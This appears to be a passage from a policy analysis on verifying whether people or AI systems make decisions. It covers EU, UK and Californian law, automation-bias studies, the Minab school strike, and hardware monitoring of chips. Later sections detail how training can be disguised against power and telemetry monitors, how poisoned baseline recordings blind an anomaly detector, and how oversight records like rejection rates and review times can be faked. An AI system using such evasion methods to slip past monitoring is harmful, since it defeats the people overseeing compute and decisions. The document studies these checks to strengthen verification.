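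Many instructions combine the two. If a bank tells its software to refuse everyone with a credit score below 90, a person has chosen the cutoff, but the scoring system assesses each applicant. The ICO likewise does not count designing a system as human involvement in the system's decisions, because the design work happens long before them and cannot change a particular outcome.

### The SCHUFA judgment

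Lawmakers and judges have also had to distinguish advice from decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, the law authorizes, or the person has explicitly consented to. Read literally, the word "solely" would let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk sign. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reports that companies generally believed a final human step kept them outside Article 22.

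A case decided in December 2023 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96%, and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. According to Noguera, a bank employee had made the final decision in her case.

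In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. They also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would not have owed the applicant, OQ, an explanation of it, and the bank generally could not have given one.

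The ruling is consistent with the third premise, even though it locates the decision in the computation. The score counts as a decision only because of how lenders use it. Nathan Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the same score could be a decision at a bank that looks at nothing else and only information at a bank that weighs it with other evidence. This is awkward for the agency, which must inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know what its customers will do with the score.

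Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how anyone will use them. Such a rule avoids the need to investigate the recipient, but it covers advice as well as decisions. That breadth is reasonable for a duty to disclose. An equally broad limit on delegation, however, would stop people from even asking a model for advice.

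The finding about "almost all cases" also shows how much the purpose of a rule matters. Banks that nearly always refuse people with low scores may be following the score blindly, or their staff may study each file and keep reaching the same conclusion. If the law wrongly treats careful banks as automated, the main harm is that they have to give borrowers some extra safeguards, whereas a state that wrongly accused another of breaking an agreement on military AI could do much more harm.

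### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act's provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on February 5, 2026. They allow organizations to make significant decisions this way, with some exceptions, mainly for sensitive data. Organizations must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A minister can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

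The ICO's draft guidance explains the phrase in more detail. The person should review every decision before it takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant evidence, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. By this standard, the office whose reviewers study 5% of files makes the other 95% of its decisions automatically.

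The Act requires much less human involvement from Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks an "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This test resembles the first condition for deciding but omits the second. The clerk who signs everything has such an opportunity, so an intelligence agency's decisions would not count as automated if the clerk signed them, although a bank's would. If states modeled a delegation limit on this wording, they could comply by having clerks sign every AI output.

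The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) narrowed its rules before adopting them. It first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which could have included the model that advises the careful loan officer. The regulations it adopted in July 2025 cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027.

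Whether a tool counts as automated decision-making technology may depend little on the technology itself. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) illustrated this with a spreadsheet, in an example the agency later deleted. A business is using automated decision-making technology if it uses a spreadsheet to find out what its best managers have in common and then promotes junior employees who share those traits, but not if a manager uses the spreadsheet to add up employees' evaluation scores and then decides whom to promote.

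The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, would have loosened Article 22 by moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. In April 2026, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, was discussing a second compromise text.

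All these rules depend on facts about the output's recipient, such as how strongly a lender relies on a score, whether a reviewer understands it, or whether anyone had a chance to say no.

The organizations themselves may get these facts wrong. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO collected evidence from more than 30 employers about automated hiring. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager therefore decides about some candidates and rubber-stamps the tool's rejection of others. The employers had volunteered to talk, as the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*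 acknowledges, and the exercise was not an audit. The evidence therefore doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an employer can sincerely report human control that doesn't exist.

### What a court can find out

These laws only work if someone can establish such facts, and courts regularly do. Aghion and Tirole suggest using court rulings as evidence of real authority, because judges who assign liability for harm increasingly consider how much control a parent company or a board actually had.

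Courts and regulators have powers that help them check whether an AI output was advice or a decision. The CJEU held that the data protection authority's decision on OQ's complaint was subject to full judicial review, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that the German court should check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly. Under the GDPR, an organization that processes personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles, and people affected by automated decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In California, a business must hand over its risk assessment reports within 30 days of a request from the CPPA or the state's attorney general, and an executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the summary information the business files is true. In draft guidance, the ICO tells organizations to record how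 a person was involved in each decision.

The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* advises employers to treat any automated scoring, filtering or ranking of candidates as automated decision-making until they can establish otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on employers, who know what their managers do.

So the third premise is sound, and finding out whether a person or the AI decides requires the power to demand evidence about people, records and working habits. A government has that power over companies in its territory, so it could in principle enforce a limit on delegation by banks or employers, though imperfectly.

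Most of this legal machinery is missing between states. Neither an American nor a Chinese court can compel the other country's officers to testify about a target list. There is also no one in the position of OQ, who knew that a lender had turned her down and had a legal right to ask why. People outside a military command rarely learn that it has made a decision. A treaty could still place the burden of proof on each state, requiring it to show that people make the decisions the treaty covers. But the Prover would choose much of the evidence, and the easiest to supply would be signed approvals, which the clerk can produce just as well as the careful officer.

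## What a record of human approval shows about who decided

One remedy is to require a person to sign every AI recommendation before anyone acts on it, and then to inspect the signatures. Because people can sign without reading, a Verifier could also ask how often reviewers reject recommendations and how long they spend on each one. How much this would help depends on how people behave when they have to approve software's recommendations.

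### How often people catch a bad recommendation

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it asked by default for permission before each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

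Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people may take more care with their own projects. But even in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

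However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and users are more likely to have an opinion about them. This suggests that approval is more informative when people are asked for it rarely and on matters of substance. A treaty that required a signature on every output might produce many signatures that show little about who decided.

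*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment on whether reviewers correct a biased AI system. The EU's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not, and others decided without AI. Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers could compare decisions made with and without AI, but an inspector reading an organization's ordinary records would not have that comparison.

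In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organizations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Later studies measured *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Explaining the suggestions doesn't reliably help. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients who needed antidepressants, and they chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Other research found that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard and people have a reason to get it right.

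People can also supervise software without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and it argues against rules that require people to approve every action.

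That is plausible for software, which is fairly easy to test, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. But watching leaves less evidence than approving. If nobody interrupts for an hour, the log looks the same whether the user was following closely or was away.

### The 95% figure from Spain

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used VioGén, an interior ministry program that estimates how likely a man who has attacked his partner or former partner is to do so again. An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, and the program adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. The level determines how much police protection the woman receives.

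According to the EDPS brief, an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. But the audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took that figure from a 2014 study, which predates the version of the form that police were using at the time of the audit. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered to examine VioGén from the inside for free, but the ministry never took up the offer or released the data. Eticas needed help from a member of Spain's Congress even to get a first meeting.

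In one passage, the audit also reports 95% of cases as 95% of officers, which is a different finding. If every officer raised five scores in a hundred, 95% of scores would be left unchanged, but no officer would be accepting every score. The overall percentage could be the same if 5% of officers reconsidered every case and the rest never did.

The figure is also harder to interpret because officers can raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high lacks the formal authority to correct it, so the case is recorded as agreement. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict for an overloaded superior.

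In 2022, the risk-assessment software VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, in Madrid, as low. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that it has become hard to say where the software's recommendation ends and the human decision begins. It also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Officers who follow it may be protecting women better than they would by relying on their own judgment, but better protection doesn't mean that the officers are making the decisions.

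### What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose a log shows that a reviewer rejected 2% of a model's recommendations. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *h* the share of bad ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good ones that the reviewer rejects. The override rate is then

*r* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The log gives the Verifier *r*, but the other three numbers are unknown. Here are three reviewers who each see 10,000 recommendations and reject 200:

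- The *careful reviewer* checks a model that errs 2% of the time and rejects exactly the 200 bad recommendations.
- The *random reviewer* has the same model but rejects one recommendation in fifty without reading any. About four of the 200 rejected recommendations are bad, and 196 bad ones go through.
- The *overwhelmed reviewer* has a worse model, which errs 10% of the time, and catches one error in five. This reviewer lets 800 bad recommendations through.

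Whether a reviewer decides anything depends on how much larger *h* is than *f*. If the two are equal, as they are for the random reviewer, rejection doesn't depend on the quality of the recommendation. Most Claude Code permission requests are probably safe, so the 3% that users refuse is a rough estimate of *f*, and the 13.6% from the experiment is a rough estimate of *h*. The testers did better than chance, but after 50 requests their refusal rate was 5%, not far above 3%. This comparison is weak evidence because the testers and the ordinary users were different people doing different work.

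The override rate still puts an upper limit on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Since *qh* cannot be larger than *r*, that share is at most *r*/*q*. If a Verifier knows from another source that at least 10% of the model's recommendations are bad, and reviewers reject only 2%, the reviewers miss at least four errors in five. A low override rate is therefore good evidence of rubber-stamping when the model is unreliable. But when the model errs only 1% of the time, a rate of 2% is consistent with a reviewer who catches everything and with one who catches almost nothing. The override rate thus becomes less informative as models improve.

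Managers can also set the rate at which staff reject recommendations. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers were allowed to change a job seeker's category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Conversely, a Prover that expected foreign inspectors to worry about a low rejection rate could tell its clerks to reject one recommendation in fifty.

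### Telling a careful reviewer from a random one

Other evidence would easily distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one if both behaved naturally. The table is based on a careful reviewer who never makes a mistake.

| Evidence | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | How a Prover could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections among 10,000 recommendations | 200 | 200 | Set a quota |
| Bad recommendations among 50 rejected ones that an expert re-examines | 50 | About 1 | Let a second model choose what to reject |
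| Planted errors caught out of 100 | 100 | About 2 | Warn the reviewer, or screen for errors with a second model |
| Rejections that two separate reviewers have in common | 200 | About 4 | Give both reviewers the same second model |
| Time spent on each file | Minutes | Seconds | Keep the file open longer |

Planted errors are the most direct test, because they supply the bad recommendations that ordinary records lack. They could even distinguish a rubber stamp who has the power to reject recommendations from one who doesn't. X-ray screening already uses this method. The EDPS describes software that inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The test can be small. With 20 planted errors, the random reviewer would catch three or more less than 1% of the time, while a reviewer who notices 90% of errors would catch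 18 on average.

Testing reviewers with planted errors requires someone to choose errors that a competent person should notice, and to stop them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. A bank could arrange this, but a military command is unlikely to let foreign inspectors put false targets into a live system. In a staged exercise, the reviewers would know to be on their guard, so failure would be more informative than success. Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study and still missed most of the dangerous commands, so there is little reason to think they would have caught more on an ordinary day. If they had caught nearly all of them, they might just have been trying harder than usual.

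A Prover can also pass the test with software. The automated check that Anthropic built caught 89% of the commands that testers mostly missed. An organization could run a similar check in the background and have its clerks reject whatever it flags. The organization's score on planted errors would rise sharply, although people would be deciding no more than before. A second model could also produce rejections that an expert would agree with, or make two reviewers agree. The earlier example of the twelve-second recommendation suggests that running such a model takes little computation.

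Review times have a similar weakness. A reviewer who approves a fifty-page file in six seconds has not read it, and a Verifier who found thousands of such approvals would have strong evidence of delegation. Keeping the file open for ten minutes is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read it, because they may have been doing something else. Longer reviews for difficult files would be more informative, but a script could imitate that pattern too, for example by waiting longer on longer files.

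The EDPS also suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. This reduces automation bias and would show how often reviewers change their minds to match the system. It works best when there is enough time. Like the other methods, it depends on reviewers being willing to follow the procedure. A reviewer who would rather not read the file could put it through another model on a different device and enter the result as their own judgment.

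A bank regulator could combine several of these checks, vary them without warning and question staff when the results looked odd. Faking all of them consistently would take effort and involve people who might reveal the deception. These checks could realistically catch a careless organization, but a state that had prepared for the inspection would be much harder to catch.

### Maven and the Minab school

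The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, has put human approval under the most public scrutiny so far. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data-analytics company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month or so.

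A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on each, because many reviewers can work at once and can start before the war does. Giving each target an hour of one person's attention would occupy 125 people for an eight-hour shift. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the US military has built up over decades, with scrutiny by military lawyers and another human check 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But former officials suggested to O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up.

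Accounts also differ on what the AI did. Albergotti reports that Maven can suggest targets and help rank them, while Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarizes documents for it. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

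On that day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Estimates of the total death toll range from just over 150 to at least 175. Air Force Times, citing an Amnesty International analysis, reported that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to the same report. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

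Several explanations have come out since:

- **Human error.** Albergotti's sources blamed intelligence analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an error on the target list.
- **Disconnected systems.** An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes.
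- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- **Reliance on AI.** An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing factor, together with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site.

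These explanations are compatible. Old data could have led Maven to recommend the school, and hurried officials could have accepted the recommendation. Mistaken strikes can also happen without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

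In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision". He said he thought the military had obeyed it, but that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that a company in that position cannot know whether anyone obeyed the principle. The problem extends beyond military customers. Anthropic acknowledged in its study of agents that it cannot see whether its customers have people review a model's output later. David Petraeus, a retired US general, likewise said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

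Both may well be right in the sense that a person approved the strike. Such approval is compatible with every explanation above, including reliance on AI. The strike would also have complied with a rule that no major operation may start without human involvement, which is one of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen promise.

If CNN's sources are right, an investigator would learn more from the bypassed warnings than from the approval. Each warning gave someone a specific reason to look again, as a planted error does, and a log of the responses would help show whether anyone did. The bypassing would also count against the simplest account of automation bias, since people overrode the software's warnings. But a foreign Verifier could read such a log only if the Pentagon handed it over, and in late October the Pentagon had not yet published its own inquiry.

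## What inspectors, power meters and on-chip mechanisms can tell about a data center

Records of human approval come from the organization under inspection, which can stage or withhold them. A Verifier might look for better evidence in the data center that runs the organization's AI, since chips draw current and give off heat regardless of what the organization records. Several instruments could collect such evidence, and in 2026 researchers tested some of them on real chips.

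### What each instrument records

An inspector inside a data center sees the building, the chips and the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which international inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are. Inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of labor and leave gaps between visits.

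A power meter records how electrical load changes over time. The Prover can change the load by changing what the chips do, but it cannot falsify the reading if the Verifier owns and secures the meter. Chips also have built-in counters for utilization, memory use, temperature and data traffic. This *telemetry* is more detailed, but the Prover's software reads it out and could substitute false values.

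Signed certificates could make such substitution much harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each chip measures its own work and signs the result with its own secret cryptographic key. A Verifier with the matching public key can then check that the figures came from that chip and that nobody has changed them. A certificate could give the size and type of a workload and the hours the chip was active. More ambitious versions might confirm that a developer had run a particular safety test.

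| Instrument | What it records | What a Verifier could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Buildings, chips, cables | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Visits are laborious and occasional |
| Power meter | Electrical load over time | Whether chips are idle or busy, and often whether they are training | Different work can draw the same power |
| Chip telemetry | Utilization, memory use, temperature, data traffic | What type of work the chips are doing | The Prover's software can falsify it |
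| Signed certificate | The chip's own measurements | The size and type of a workload | It needs hardware that resists tampering |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as ready for use. On-chip metering still needs research, and the paper cites an estimate that chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely enough. When the paper came out in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training, but experiments since then have produced some figures.

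### Recognizing training

During inference, data only passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an update, which changes the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update stands out most. Its speed depends on how fast data moves in and out of memory, so the chip briefly calculates less and its power draw dips.

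Researchers clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and made 930 five-second recordings of its current. The recordings covered 17 freely downloadable language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. A *classifier*, a program that learns categories from labeled examples, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on.

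Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It identified at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest one. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

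Telemetry gives similar results. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in signals once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. They ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 16 or 19 workloads without machine learning (the paper gives both numbers). Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training.

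Over five rounds, they alternately devised new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of how the existing classifier worked, and for some disguises it caught as little as 6% of the training. After being retrained on other disguises from that round, but not the one being tested, it caught 43% to 87%. These results also assume that the Prover cannot falsify the counters. Preventing that would take secure hardware of the kind O'Gara and colleagues propose.

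### Checking chips against a declaration

A Verifier may be able to detect forbidden work without anticipating how it will be disguised. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor using only recordings of permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor raised an alarm at anything else. In a day of testing on one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, half of them within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

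The monitor learns from recordings that the Prover's chips have to produce, so a Prover that secretly trained a model during the recording session could teach the monitor to accept training. In one test, adding 18 contaminated five-second stretches to 340 clean ones hid one form of training completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson therefore advises the Verifier to supervise the recording and to test the monitor regularly with known training work. The experiment also used only a very small model on a single chip, and nobody had tuned the disguises to defeat this monitor.

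An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor's alarm was on almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and the monitor could not distinguish that work from training.

The monitor has to recognize two kinds of inference, because reading a prompt and generating text load the chip differently. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. But this distinction would not help tell apart the four bank offices in the earlier example, because the chips do the same work in all of them.

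### Metering a whole building

Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data center would be a big job, so a meter on the building's power supply is more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what such a meter could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall. The frequency of this cycle drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so the paper adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a drifting signal.

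On simulated data, this method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, and falsely flagged 1% of recordings in which inference replaced the run. The meter must take at least two readings a second. Only one of eight disguises substantially reduced detection, and its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. But large runs last for weeks, and when the researchers combined a full day of readings, they caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

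Nobody has yet repeated this with a real data center. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built their own model of inference and have not checked it against real power readings. This matters because the method detects a rhythm in power use, and some inference has one too. The researchers mention bulk jobs, in which chips process a large batch of inputs in step.

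Suppose a benefits ministry runs a large batch of claims through a model overnight and sets off the alarm. It would show inspectors that its chips had only run inference, meaning that a model had spent the night assessing claims. That would clear the ministry under a treaty on training, but inspectors enforcing a limit on delegation would still have to find out what officials did with the assessments in the morning.

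### Certifying that chips do only inference

Rahman and Tajdari put the basic question for governance as "Is a monitored GPU being used for training?" (GPUs are the processors used in all these experiments.) Under a limit on training, the Prover wants to prove that the answer is no. But delegation happens during inference, so a bank whose model decides every loan would get the same certificate of no training as a bank whose staff treat the model's output as advice.

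A perfect classifier would not change this, since both banks are doing inference. The instruments are also designed not to reveal content. Telemetry can show that a chip is training without exposing the model, the data or the customers, which makes companies and states more likely to accept it. This also means it can't show whether the chip was assessing a loan or writing a poem, or what anyone did with the result.

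Cabling is a partial exception, because it can reveal a direct connection from a model to a payment system or a weapon. If the servers had no outside connection, someone would have to carry each output out by hand, but that person, like the clerk, might still pass on everything the model recommends.

### Limits that leave inference alone

Some proposals are designed to restrict training but not inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center's chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips in a group might exchange more than 400 gigabits a second, but the group's link to the outside might carry only one megabit a second. This is meant to make large training runs perhaps a hundred times slower while inference continues as usual. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

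The method works because training and inference exchange very different amounts of data. Chips that train a model together have to share their proposed changes to its parameters. With 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one full exchange is 1.6 × 10^12 bits, which would take more than 18 days at one megabit a second. Even compressed a hundredfold, the data would take over four hours to send, and a training run needs many exchanges.

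Inference only has to send text in and out. The office in the earlier example handles 10,000 files a day at 60,000 tokens each, or about 6,900 tokens a second. If each token takes 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 131,072, the office needs about 0.12 megabits a second, an eighth of what the slow link can carry. Loading the model over that link would also take 18 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest periodically allowing a fast connection for this, for example once every 48 hours.

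O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would themselves enforce such groups, and they also want to preserve inference and smaller-scale training. This is possible because training a large model takes far more chips than running it. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes 8,000 racks of chips for training a model with a trillion parameters, but estimates that a handful of racks could run it for users.

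A stricter version could restrict some inference. With groups of only four chips, the largest models would run very slowly, because they would not fit in one group's memory. A state could still delegate decisions to a smaller model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports doubts about the long-term value of bandwidth limits against training, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The dispersed training that Rahman modeled used links of 100 megabits a second, a hundred times the proposed limit. If developers learned to train over links of one megabit a second, the limit, which would not restrict delegation in any case, would no longer restrict training either.

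### If training and inference become harder to separate

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. A developer can get better answers from a finished model without more training, by letting it compute longer on each one. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. If training and inference come to load chips in similar ways, classifiers will be less able to tell them apart.

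The paper presents this as a possibility and does not measure it. The later experiments still found clear differences between training and inference. But Gargiulo and Kulp did not test reinforcement learning, so their results provide little evidence about the type of training that is already hardest to distinguish from inference.

If the distinction did break down, governments that worry about powerful models would have to monitor inference too, and according to the paper, nobody has yet worked out a comprehensive way to govern it. The extra monitoring would give a Verifier better figures for how much inference an organization does, and might also reveal models that keep learning while in use. If the benefits ministry's model updated its parameters each night from the day's claims, monitoring could identify the updates as training. The Verifier would then know that the model was learning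 from the claims, but would not know whether the model was also deciding them.

### A ceiling on inference

These methods can set an upper limit on how much inference a site could have done. An inspector who counts the chips knows the most inference they could do in a day. Power meter readings might lower that limit, since every operation takes energy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how far it could do so if the Prover tried to hide extra work. Let *D* be the number of declared operations and *H* the number of hidden ones, with energy costs of *a* and *b* per operation, and let *o* be the energy that goes on everything else. The meter shows

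*aD* + *bH* + *o*.

The Verifier knows the total and *D*, but the other values can vary. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, one operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the format in which the chip stored numbers. Even within a single format, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A Prover whose declared work uses 1.10 picojoules per operation can therefore claim that it uses 2.19 and put the difference toward hidden work. Hidden operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the Prover can hide about two operations for each one it declares.

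The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both constraints, the researchers found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's entire capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format. It is a cautious upper bound, but they also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With all the additional checks they considered, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the bound fell to 0.059.

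Reducing it that far would be a real achievement for a limit on training, but it leaves a lot of room for delegation, as do the margins of error in compute accounting. If the same figure applied to a data center with 100,000 chips, the Prover could hide the work of 5,900 of them, or nearly three million recommendations a day at the office's rate. A Prover that wants to delegate also has no need to hide anything, because it can use the inference it has declared.

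A ceiling would therefore rule out large-scale delegation only if an organization had very few chips relative to the number of decisions it makes. At the office's rate, two or three chips could have produced a recommendation on every target US forces struck on the first day of the war against Iran.

### Hidden sites and idle chips

Instruments can also help a Verifier find data centers the Prover has not declared. Infrared images can reveal one by its heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Scher and Thiergart expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than searching for buildings. Either method would find a site for a large training run much more easily than one for delegation. The training site in the earlier example drew about 40 megawatts, whereas the office's twenty chips would draw about 28 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary server room.

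It is easier to establish whether a declared site is idle or busy. If a military command attacked a thousand targets while its data center was idle, the AI there was not choosing targets at the time. But it might have drawn up the list the week before, or the command might have used a few servers somewhere else. If the data center was busy, a model there might have been choosing the targets or summarizing reports for the officers who chose them, and the load would not show which.

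## What a complete record of inputs and outputs would leave open

Power readings and chip certificates don't show what people asked a model or what it answered. Suppose a state also gave the Verifier every prompt and output, with proof of which model produced each output. No state has offered anything close to this, but such a record would be a good test of the fourth premise in the argument for pessimism, that what separates advice from a decision lies outside the computation. If the premise is right, even a complete record should not show who decides.

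### How a Verifier could check inference

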